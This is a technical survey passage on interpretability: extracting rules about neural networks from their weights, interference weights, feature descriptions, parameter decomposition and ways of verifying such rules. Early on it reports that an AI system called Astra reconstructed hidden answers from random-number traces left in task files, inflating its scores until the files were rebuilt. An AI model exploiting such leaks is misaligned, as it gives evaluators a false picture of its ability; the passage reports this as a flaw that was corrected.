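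The signs of weights and biases can also justify a statement about every input. Astra had to merge parts of two photo classifiers whose hidden neurons received only positive numbers or zero. It noticed that most of these neurons had no negative weights or biases, so their totals could never be negative and the rectifier never changed them. Astra could therefore replace that majority with a small linear calculation. It passed all 70 cases, which Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani graded on photographs it had never seen.

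The failures were mostly on questions about real photographs, where the weights give a less clear answer. In one task, Astra had to match the 12 outputs of a classifier to 12 breeds of cats and dogs. It compared the outputs' weights and correctly concluded that similar weights belong to breeds that look alike, but this similarity does not show which breed is which. Suppose two outputs have the weights (2, 1, 0.3, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0.3) for the same four features. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the difference between their scores is 0.3 times the difference between the third and fourth features, so only the two small weights affect which of the two breeds scores higher.

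Astra never ran the classifier in this task. It passed seven of ten cases when it knew seven of the 12 names in advance, and one of ten when it knew none. A single swapped pair was enough to fail a case. In an early version of the task, Astra passed four of five cases, but some of the files contained traces of the random numbers used to create the networks, and Astra could reconstruct hidden answers from them. After Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani rebuilt the files, it passed none of five.

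Ahmed found a similar confusion between structure and meaning. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the signs of the output weights separate vehicles from animals. Claude Opus 5.5 found this division from the weights alone. Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were in positions where CIFAR-10 normally has animals. The language model still found the division but named the classes in their usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. This was a single run without tools, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen, but it shows that a correct label can come from the reader's memory rather than from the weights.

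In another pair of tasks, Astra predicted the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. It had to say whether changes to a classifier's last layer would make it better or worse at recognising a breed, and was right about all ten changes in each of 30 cases. It was right about all ten repairs in only 2 of 40 cases when it had to say whether each repair would bring a damaged classifier to within 8 percentage points of its original accuracy. The tasks used different networks, and some answers to the first may have been guessable from how the changes were made. The contrast still makes sense, because a few signs can settle the direction, while the size depends on how often the relevant features occur in real photographs.

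Running the network helps only if the inputs are suitable. On tasks that depended on unseen data, Astra failed in 41% of cases where it ran nothing and 20% of cases where it ran the network at least once. These were different tasks, so the runs may not explain the lower failure rate. In one failure, Astra tested a merged classifier on 36 images it had generated, and the classifier's predictions matched the original's on all of them. On real photographs, the merged classifier had lost 13 percentage points of accuracy.

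The 69% is not a fixed limit on what weights can reveal about behaviour on real data. Some networks store averages and variances from their training in normalisation layers, and Astra used these to work out how colours vary together in photographs it had no access to. A newer version, Astra 6.2, passed 14 of 15 cases with unseen photographs, while the original had passed only one. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had chosen tasks on which the original did worst. All the networks are small, with at most about 2.4 million parameters, and none is a language model.

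## Reading connections between features from the weights

A language model's weights mostly connect unlabeled components, so researchers instead read the virtual weights between tokens or features that a person can label. These virtual weights are the same for every text, so a table of them could in principle describe a module on all its inputs. But superposition fills the table with connections that do nothing useful.

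### From two vectors to one weight

A transcoder feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector e is the direction in the residual stream that activates it, and its decoder vector d is what it adds to the stream when it is active. The virtual weight from feature i to a feature j in a later layer is the dot product

V_ij = d_i · e_j

If d_i is (2, 1) and e_j is (0.5, −0.2), the virtual weight is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. When feature i has an activation of 3, it adds 2.4 to the total that determines whether feature j becomes active. A token's embedding can replace d_i, and the vector that scores a possible next token can replace e_j.

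In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mostly explain one prompt at a time by mapping which features contributed to the output. They use virtual weights to find what holds across prompts. Their features write to several layers, so they add up the decoder vectors for all the layers between features i and j before taking the dot product. The result covers only the direct path, but feature i can also affect feature j through attention heads or other features.

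### Why superposition forces unwanted connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study the problem in small artificial networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The simplest network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then approximately restores it as relu(Wᵀh + b). The virtual weights from the original features to the restored ones are U = WᵀW.

For the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, and with b = 0, the matrix U is

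| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network only has to copy each feature, so the ideal matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank three, but U has rank at most two because everything passes through two numbers, so no choice of W can produce it. The six values of −0.5 are interference weights. They appear even though the features are clean, so finding the right features does not remove them.

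Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference weights. The first splits every observed weight into two parts:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference weight

The ideal weight is the one the network would have if it did not need to compress its features. Under the second definition, a virtual weight is interference if ablating it (setting it to zero) lowers the loss, the quantity that training minimises, or leaves it unchanged.

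The definitions agree on the matrix above. Deleting the weight from feature 2 to feature 1 corrects the restored feature 1 from 0.5 to 1 when both features have the value 1, and changes nothing when only one feature is present. But the definitions can disagree. If an observed weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 1, the weight contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition, but all of it is real under the second because deleting it would raise the loss.

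Ignoring small weights does not reliably remove interference, because interference weights can be larger than real ones. Suppose the third feature should be 0.3 times its original value, so the last row of the matrix becomes −0.15, −0.15 and 0.3. A filter that keeps only weights of size 0.4 or more then deletes a real weight and keeps four interference weights. Olah and colleagues found such overlap in size when they trained a network to compress a more complex circuit with 128 features into 16 dimensions, and they point to the same pattern in a feature for base64 text from an earlier one-layer language model. They describe their note as very preliminary, but the argument from rank does not depend on their experiments.

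Retraining can help distinguish real weights from interference weights. When Olah and colleagues trained a simpler toy network twice from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and predicted tokens.

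The expanded model has about 331 million weights. The direct path alone has 21 million, one from each of the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions to each of the 4,096 possible next tokens. In the original model, all these connections share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. The expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original if it includes a correction for the transcoder's errors.

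Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to the score of a possible next token j, the formulas are

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

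helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·c_j]

Here, s is the activation of the source, p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j, and c_j is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The invented numbers below, for positions where the source token is present (s = 1), show how a large weight can matter less than a small one.

| | Large weight | Small weight |
|---|---|---|
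| Virtual weight | 3 | 1 |
| Probability the model gives to token j | 0.1% | 30% |
| How often j is the next token | never | 30% |
| Effectiveness | 0.0045 | 0.105 |
| Helpfulness | −0.001 | +0.09 |

The large weight has little effect because other paths have already made its target very unlikely. It is still slightly harmful, since the little probability it adds always goes to a wrong token.

Turner and colleagues found a real weight like this when they examined how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The last step is to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and it is harmful. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E"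 up to second place, behind "T". Both "IN" and "utions" are tokens, so badly chosen features cannot explain the large weight between them.

The model completes a word correctly with "E" because its direct, attention and MLP paths all give that token a fairly high score. But the direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". A person who read the strongest connection in each path would therefore get three wrong predictions.

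In other cases, the largest weights are the useful ones. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of European words. These large weights are quite helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. The pattern is less clear for a feature for the ends of French and other European words. Its largest weights lead to Arabic script, and even after sorting by effectiveness, some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

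Another feature shows why it can be necessary to combine several paths. It is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of program declarations, yet its weight from the line-break token is unremarkable. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the attention path cancels them almost exactly at each position. The feature distinguishes line breaks through its negative weights from other whitespace tokens. Attention to the surrounding code pushes the feature towards activity on both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights cancel most of that push on the other whitespace.

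Turner and colleagues found that the most effective weights across the whole model are overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 1%. Removing 85% raises the loss by 0.07 nats. But removing 70% still leaves about 99 million weights, 34 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of the weights, which roughly matches that parameter count, makes the model's predictions much worse.

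Better filtering may not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. Measurement noise around zero would also make about half of the weights look helpful, but Turner and colleagues still found that tens of percent were helpful when they counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero. But most of these weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all virtual weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness. Keeping only those weights would give a much smaller description, but deleting many weights together can have a different effect from deleting each one alone.

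Turner and colleagues conclude that large virtual weights are a real part of the model's computation and so are not inherently misleading, but that they are not guaranteed to be helpful or even effective. They think further progress depends on describing the model in different units, because even without the interference, the model remains dense when described in tokens and transcoder features.

### Adding data to the weights

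Measuring the effect of every virtual weight is impractical in a large model, where millions of features form trillions of pairs. Ameisen and colleagues use a correction that needs less computation, based on which features are active together. In an 18-layer model, they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games. Many of these weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Some pairs of features are never active on the same text, so a large weight between them has no effect in practice.

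Their first measure, expected residual attribution (ERA), is the average contribution of feature i to feature j at the positions where j is active, counting all other positions as zero. The second, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more importance to positions where j is strongly active:

ERA_ij = E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)] × V_ij

TWERA_ij = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) × V_ij

E stands for the average over a collection of texts. Suppose there are 10,000 tokens and the source feature has an activation of 4 on 100 of them. Each of three possible targets has an activation of 1 whenever it is active:

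| Target | Virtual weight | Tokens where active | Of these, source also active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

Both measures correctly discard the connection to A. B's virtual weight is ten times as large as C's, but TWERA ranks C higher because C is active only when the source is. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some extremely small virtual weights in their model had high TWERA values.

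Many more of the game feature's connections made sense after they were sorted by TWERA. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because features that are active on the same texts tend to concern the same topics. Sorting by co-occurrence alone, without the weights, could also produce a list that looks sensible.

These measures also handle inhibition badly. If feature i suppresses feature j so strongly that they are never active together, both ERA and TWERA are zero despite this strong effect. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness measure avoids this problem for connections to features by recalculating whether the target feature would become active without the weight.

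Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared such measures on their own version of Olah and colleagues' 128-feature network, for which the correct circuit is known. Two methods based on the loss identified the real weights far better than raw size, ERA or TWERA. One estimates each weight's importance from gradients of the loss. The other, Matryoshka attribution, trains a score for every weight so that the network still works when only the highest-scoring weights remain. The network reduced with these scores had a lower loss than the full one, as one would expect if the deleted weights were interference. However, the test network has only 16,384 virtual weights, so this does not show that the methods would take a manageable amount of compute on a large language model.

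Studying fewer features also reduces interference. Ameisen and colleagues took 10,000 addition prompts with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 raise the scores of answers ending in 5. The weights are unchanged, but the conclusions apply only to addition, and the features may have other connections that matter elsewhere.

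### WeightLens

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to describe features without collecting their activations on a large set of texts. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the feature's other connections. It measures this with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a weight exceeds the average. Working from the earliest layer to the latest, it describes each transcoder feature in three steps:

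1. Calculate the virtual weight from every token in the vocabulary to the feature. Tokens with a z-score above 4 (for GPT-2) or 4.5 (for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B) become candidates.
2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. If one has a z-score above 3, add the tokens from its description to the candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

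The last step is necessary because high z-scores can occur by chance. If the weights from 50,000 tokens were normally distributed noise, one or two would exceed a z-score of 4. Among 16,384 features in an earlier layer, about 22 would exceed a z-score of 3.

One Gemma feature in layer 20 shows why step 2 helps. It responds to the word "all", but its strongest token weights come from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A feature in layer 18 connects to it very strongly, and that feature's strongest tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". The layer 20 feature inherits these tokens, which describe it correctly.

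Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens's feature descriptions with those a language model writes from the texts that most activate each feature. On about 250 features per layer, WeightLens generally scored higher for clarity, which measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature. It also scored higher for responsiveness, which measures whether the feature is more active on matching texts than on random ones. But it scored lower for purity, which falls if the feature is also active on texts the description does not cover. All methods scored poorly at predicting a feature's effect on the model's output.

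WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. It mostly fails on features that depend on context. For example, a feature in Gemma's layer 3 responds to Python code for drawing charts. It has a strong connection from a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", but "plots" alone does not activate it, so the validation step discards the word. The token "receptor" passes validation and also activates the feature in ordinary text, so the final description is true but misses the programming context. Activation-based descriptions were also poor for the features that WeightLens could not describe.

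Golimblevskaia and colleagues look for tokens that activate a feature in any context, but their validation step tests each token with no context. The test therefore supports only a narrower rule, such as "If the text consists only of 'receptor', then the feature is active". It does not establish the rule "If the current token is 'receptor', then the feature is active", because attention to earlier words could keep the feature inactive.

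### Looking for better units

The numbers in the model's own weight matrices might seem the most natural units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule can state when a single MLP weight matters. They set the weight to zero, listed the positions in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a small program that picks out such positions. To test the program, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

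recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored at those positions − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − original loss)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it at the positions the program selects reduces that increase to 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. For a good program, restoring the weight at all the other positions must also recover almost nothing, and the program may select at most half of the text.

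The rules were reliable on new text for only 0.4% and 1.5% of the weights in two ordinary models, compared with 9.6% and 15% of the nonzero weights in two weight-sparse models. Weight-sparse models are trained with most weights kept at zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Given these results, single weights are poor units for describing an ordinary model, at least with rules this short. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

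Parameter decomposition looks for better units by splitting each weight matrix into simpler matrices that add up to it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent measures the input along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows superposition. Training is meant to find subcomponents such that only a few are necessary on any given input.

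Bushnaq and colleagues count subcomponents as unnecessary only if the output stays nearly the same when any combination of them is partly or completely removed. Removing them all at once is not enough, because their effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. The researchers cannot try every combination, so they test random ones and also search for those that change the output most.

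They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. According to the online version of the paper, the method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position. The original model's loss was 2.71. Keeping only the necessary subcomponents raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. A long enough search also found damaging combinations that drastically changed the output, so the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents still contain something the model uses.

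The prompt "The princess lost" shows how much the strict test matters. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. With only six subcomponents left on, the probability rises to 0.895. These six form two paths. One carries information about gender from "princess", and the other responds to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. But when Bushnaq and colleagues partly restored the other subcomponents in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 subcomponents, it was 0.443 under the same kind of test. The six subcomponents can produce the word, but they leave out whatever suppresses the alternatives, so they do not explain how the full model arrives at it.

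In the same model, one subcomponent of the query matrix in layer 1 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Calculations from the weights show that it interacts most strongly with two subcomponents of the key matrix, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". This suggests that the query subcomponent detects phrases such as "it is" and "there are". Data and ablation support this, since the subcomponent also responds to the verb in "he is" but is usually not necessary there. The detector is crude, because it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

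Turner and colleagues point out that multiplying subcomponents of successive matrices again gives virtual weights, which will contain similar interference. It is also unclear whether subcomponents are better units than transcoder features. Subcomponents gave a lower loss for the same number of active units when each method used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when both used the same objective.

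### Which conclusions the evidence supports

A claim about a connection can concern what it could do, what it does on ordinary text, or whether the model needs it. These claims require different evidence:

| Evidence | Conclusion it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight alone | Feature i directly pushes feature j up or down whenever i is active | Whether this ever matters, and whether other paths cancel it |
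| Virtual weight and a test on one token | The token activates the feature by itself | What happens in a longer text |
| Virtual weight and activation statistics | The two features are active together, and i contributes to j on such text | Whether the contribution changes the output |
| Ablation averaged over many texts | The connection changes predictions on such texts, for better or worse | Other kinds of text, and removing several connections together |
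| Ablation in many combinations on one input | The remaining components are enough for this output, whatever happens to the others | Other inputs, and combinations that nobody tried |

The conclusion in the first row, that the direct path raises the score of "utions" if the current token is "IN", is weak but true for every text. The stronger claim that the model predicts "utions" after "IN" is false, although the same weight seems to suggest it. The same caution applies to the attention-head rules that Friedman and colleagues ranked by weight alone.

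Researchers can use data and ablation to leave out connections that do nothing on ordinary text, but the resulting description may fail on unusual text. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think these weights are probably safe to ignore when studying whether a model has the intended aims, but they are not fully convinced.

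Even strong evidence that a weight is harmful does not show why it exists. Turner and colleagues attribute the connection from "IN" to "utions" to superposition, because training would not have made it large if it could have set each virtual weight separately. That is plausible, and retraining the model from a different random start would help test it. If the connection is a side effect of superposition, a different token should probably replace "utions" in the retrained model.

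## Checking whether extracted rules are true of the module

A single input that satisfies a rule's condition but not its conclusion refutes the rule. Failing to find such an input is weaker evidence that the rule is true, and its strength depends on which inputs someone has tested.

### Random inputs

If a rule fails on a share p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n successes, at 95% confidence:

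p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a rule holds on 3,000 random inputs, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million inputs.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. For example, the rule "at least two of a, b and c" for Towell and Shavlik's method passes any number of random tests if its three exceptions never occur in the data. Only inputs that satisfy a rule's condition test it, so if the condition holds for 1% of inputs, 3,000 inputs test the rule only about 30 times, and the bound on its failure rate when it applies rises to about 10%. Generating inputs that satisfy the condition, as TREPAN does, avoids this.

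Rules must also be tested on inputs that weren't used to extract them. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) reports a rule that predicts when an image classifier will confuse cars and trucks, using thresholds on three of the 263,168 activations in one layer. The rule was right about all 21 training images it covered. If those images had been new, this would suggest a failure rate below about 14%. But the program had chosen the thresholds to fit those images, and on new ones the rule was right only 36% of the time. Testing many rules causes a milder version of the same problem, because some false rules will pass by luck. Of 100 rules that each fail on 0.1% of inputs, about five will pass all 3,000 tests if each is tested on 3,000 inputs.

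### Unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models that match the original on familiar data also match it on new data. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the second layer has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and it does this by comparing nesting depths.

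The researchers simplified this layer's queries and keys by keeping only the directions along which they varied most across 1,000 training texts. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the transformer had learned.

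Another simplification, giving all the attention to the highest-scoring token, had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original on every test except strings with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. Crisp rules for attention heads make the same kind of simplification, so they too could make a model look more reliable than it is.

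Friedman and colleagues found that the reduced queries and keys kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer differences that the model needed for new strings. A direction can be essential even if the data vary little along it. In a small demonstration in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network reduced to its two main directions still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one.

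The gap also appeared in models trained on Java code. For words that had occurred earlier in the code, simplifying one attention head left 75% of predictions unchanged on Java and as few as 61% on other programming languages. This head seemed to be an induction head, the copying mechanism that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' programs also reproduced. Java code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, although deeper nesting had caused failures in the bracket task. It is therefore hard to predict which new data will expose a bad description.

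### Interventions

An intervention changes something that the rule mentions and keeps everything else fixed. A single intervention can refute a misleading surrogate. For example, if a rule mentions x₂ only because x₂ always equalled x₁ in the recorded data, setting x₂ to 1 while keeping x₁ at 0 exposes the error.

Researchers can test a rule about activations with an interchange intervention. They record an activation while the model runs on one input, then copy it into a run on another input. If a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Causal scrubbing, which Barez and colleagues also describe, swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is correct, the model's behaviour should not change.

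The outcome is usually a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly performs a task, typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Such scores also depend on what replaces the components outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size. In one group of pairs, the circuit that did worse on new data scored higher in 24.4% of pairs when the replacements were activations from other inputs, and in 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they were averages.

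An intervention can also put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites experiments in which edited activations produced the expected output through an alternate pathway, so the result did not show how the model normally reaches its answer.

### Verbal descriptions of neurons

Describing a neuron with a phrase such as "years between 2000 and 2003" states a rule in ordinary language, which implies that the neuron is active on text about those years and inactive on everything else. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 in GPT-4's own evaluation.

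Even these descriptions were often wrong. On average, the neuron was inactive on 36% of the texts its description covered, and the description missed half of the texts on which the neuron was active. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

The high scores came from an easy test, which used five texts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000" and "2001". The description is wrong in about half the cases it covers. But if one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will reveal the error. Asking people to compare a description with a neuron's strongest activations has the same weakness. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this comparison measures only recall,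 so it does not penalise a description for being too broad.

Huang and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on tasks such as converting units and changing verb tenses. Neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons, except on tasks involving numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had far more effect. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to where the model stores information it uses. Describing neurons individually may be part of the problem, since the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

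Some descriptions are too vague to test. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". For example, "pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or only pizza toppings. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free text with a structured language and scores precision, recall and causal effect separately.

Newer verbal methods still produce false descriptions. Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in sentences and check each sentence by reconstructing the activations from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this test cannot detect a false statement whose wording leads to nearly the same reconstruction, but that an intervention can. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the method's developers found that the rate of invented claims does not fall with training. Claims about the general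 topic were right more often than claims about specific details.

### Proof

For a single neuron, proof is easy. One of the rules for Craven's neuron was that x₁ ≥ 0.95, x₂ ≥ 0.95 and x₅ ≤ 0.1 guarantee an output of 1. To check it, give every input the least favourable value that the rule allows:

6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0 − 4 × 0.1 = 9.1 > 9

With several neurons, this shortcut can fail because the neurons may reach their worst cases at different inputs. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) + relu(1 − x) always equals 1, but adding the two neurons' separate maximums gives 2, so the shortcut cannot prove the true rule "the output is at most 1.5". An exact check has to account for which neurons can be on together, as the exact trees for ReLU networks do.

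Wurm proves that checking rules for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, whether the rules are axis-aligned, oblique, M-of-N or monotonicity rules. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can verify quickly. For a false rule, the certificate lists which neurons are on and which conditions hold for some counterexample. A computer can then find an input that fits this pattern by solving linear inequalities. "Complete" means that every other problem in co-NP can be translated efficiently into rule checking, so a method that checked every rule in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP.

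Wurm shows the hardness by translating 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. An example is (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). Let f be the function that raises negative numbers to 0, lowers numbers above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, which a few rectifiers can compute. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

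1. For each variable, compute f(2xᵢ − 1) for "xᵢ is true" and f(1 − 2xᵢ) for "xᵢ is false". At most one of the two is positive.
2. For each clause, add the values of its three terms and apply f. The result is positive only if at least one term is.
3. Add the results for all q clauses, subtract q − 1 and apply a rectifier.

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". In the example, the input (1, 0, 1) gives both clauses the value 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the rule is false. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every input gives at least one clause the value 0, and the output is always 0. The rule is therefore true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

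Wurm also calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. The rules "if x ≤ 0, then the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, then the output is 0" have both properties. Without the second rule, the set is still consistent but no longer exhaustive, since the constant 0 and relu(x) both obey the first rule. Checking either property is co-NP-hard for axis-aligned, oblique and M-of-N rules.

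A further theorem shows that if a finite set of axis-aligned, oblique and M-of-N rules is consistent and exhaustive, only a ReLU network with a constant output can satisfy it. If the output is not constant, some small box of inputs has varying outputs even though each rule's condition either holds throughout the box or fails throughout it. A second network can rearrange the outputs inside that box without breaking a rule. The theorem applies to numerical outputs, so it does not contradict the exact rules for Craven's threshold neuron. Nor does it contradict the exact trees for ReLU networks, because their leaves contain formulas that link the output to the input, while the conclusions of Wurm's rules involve only the output.

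Co-NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and it does not prove that even those take exponential time. A particular rule may still be easy to check, and Chang and colleagues verified their small controllers without difficulty.

### A proved rule for handwritten digits

Prophecy, the program that produced the rule about cars and trucks, records the activations of one layer, fits a decision tree that predicts the network's behaviour from them, and keeps as rules the paths that made no mistakes on the training data. It then passes a rule to Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples and can prove that there are none.

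Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small network for MNIST digits. One rule predicts the digit 5 from twelve thresholds on the ten neurons of the last layer, and it covered 4,332 training images. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove that 5 scores higher than every other digit whenever the pixels and the layer's activations stay within the ranges observed in those images. The proof therefore covers only part of the region that the rule describes, but that part includes infinitely many untested inputs.

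The rule is less informative than it seems from the proof. The ten neurons appear to be the network's scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the score for every other digit except 9 to be at most 1,778.3. These thresholds alone guarantee that 5 scores higher than eight of the nine other digits.

A rule for the digit 2, based on which neurons were on in the previous layer, would have explained more. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three. The rule was right on 94.7% of test images, although it was also marked wrong whenever the network itself mistook another digit for a 2. Checking the images where the rule was marked wrong could have shown whether the proof was worth attempting.

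Prophecy shrinks the region each time a proof fails, if necessary down to a single training image, for which the proof is guaranteed to succeed. Knowing that Prophecy proved a rule therefore means little without knowing the region the proof covers.

### Several explanations for one network

Rules that are true of the same module cannot contradict each other, but they can support conflicting explanations of how it produces its output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 if both inputs are off, 1 if one is on and 2 if both are on. The neuron computes "or" if the cutoff for counting it as active is 0.5, and "and" if the cutoff is 1.5. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different accounts of what the next layer does with the neuron's output.

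In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to the neurons in each circuit. They also used interchange interventions to test two different XOR algorithms, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 placements in the network.

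The median number of interpretations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many interpretations can fit them, and training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

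Two largely different circuits in a language model can also do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They searched for a circuit that prefers "Mary" to "John" with the rest of the network switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both were right every time.

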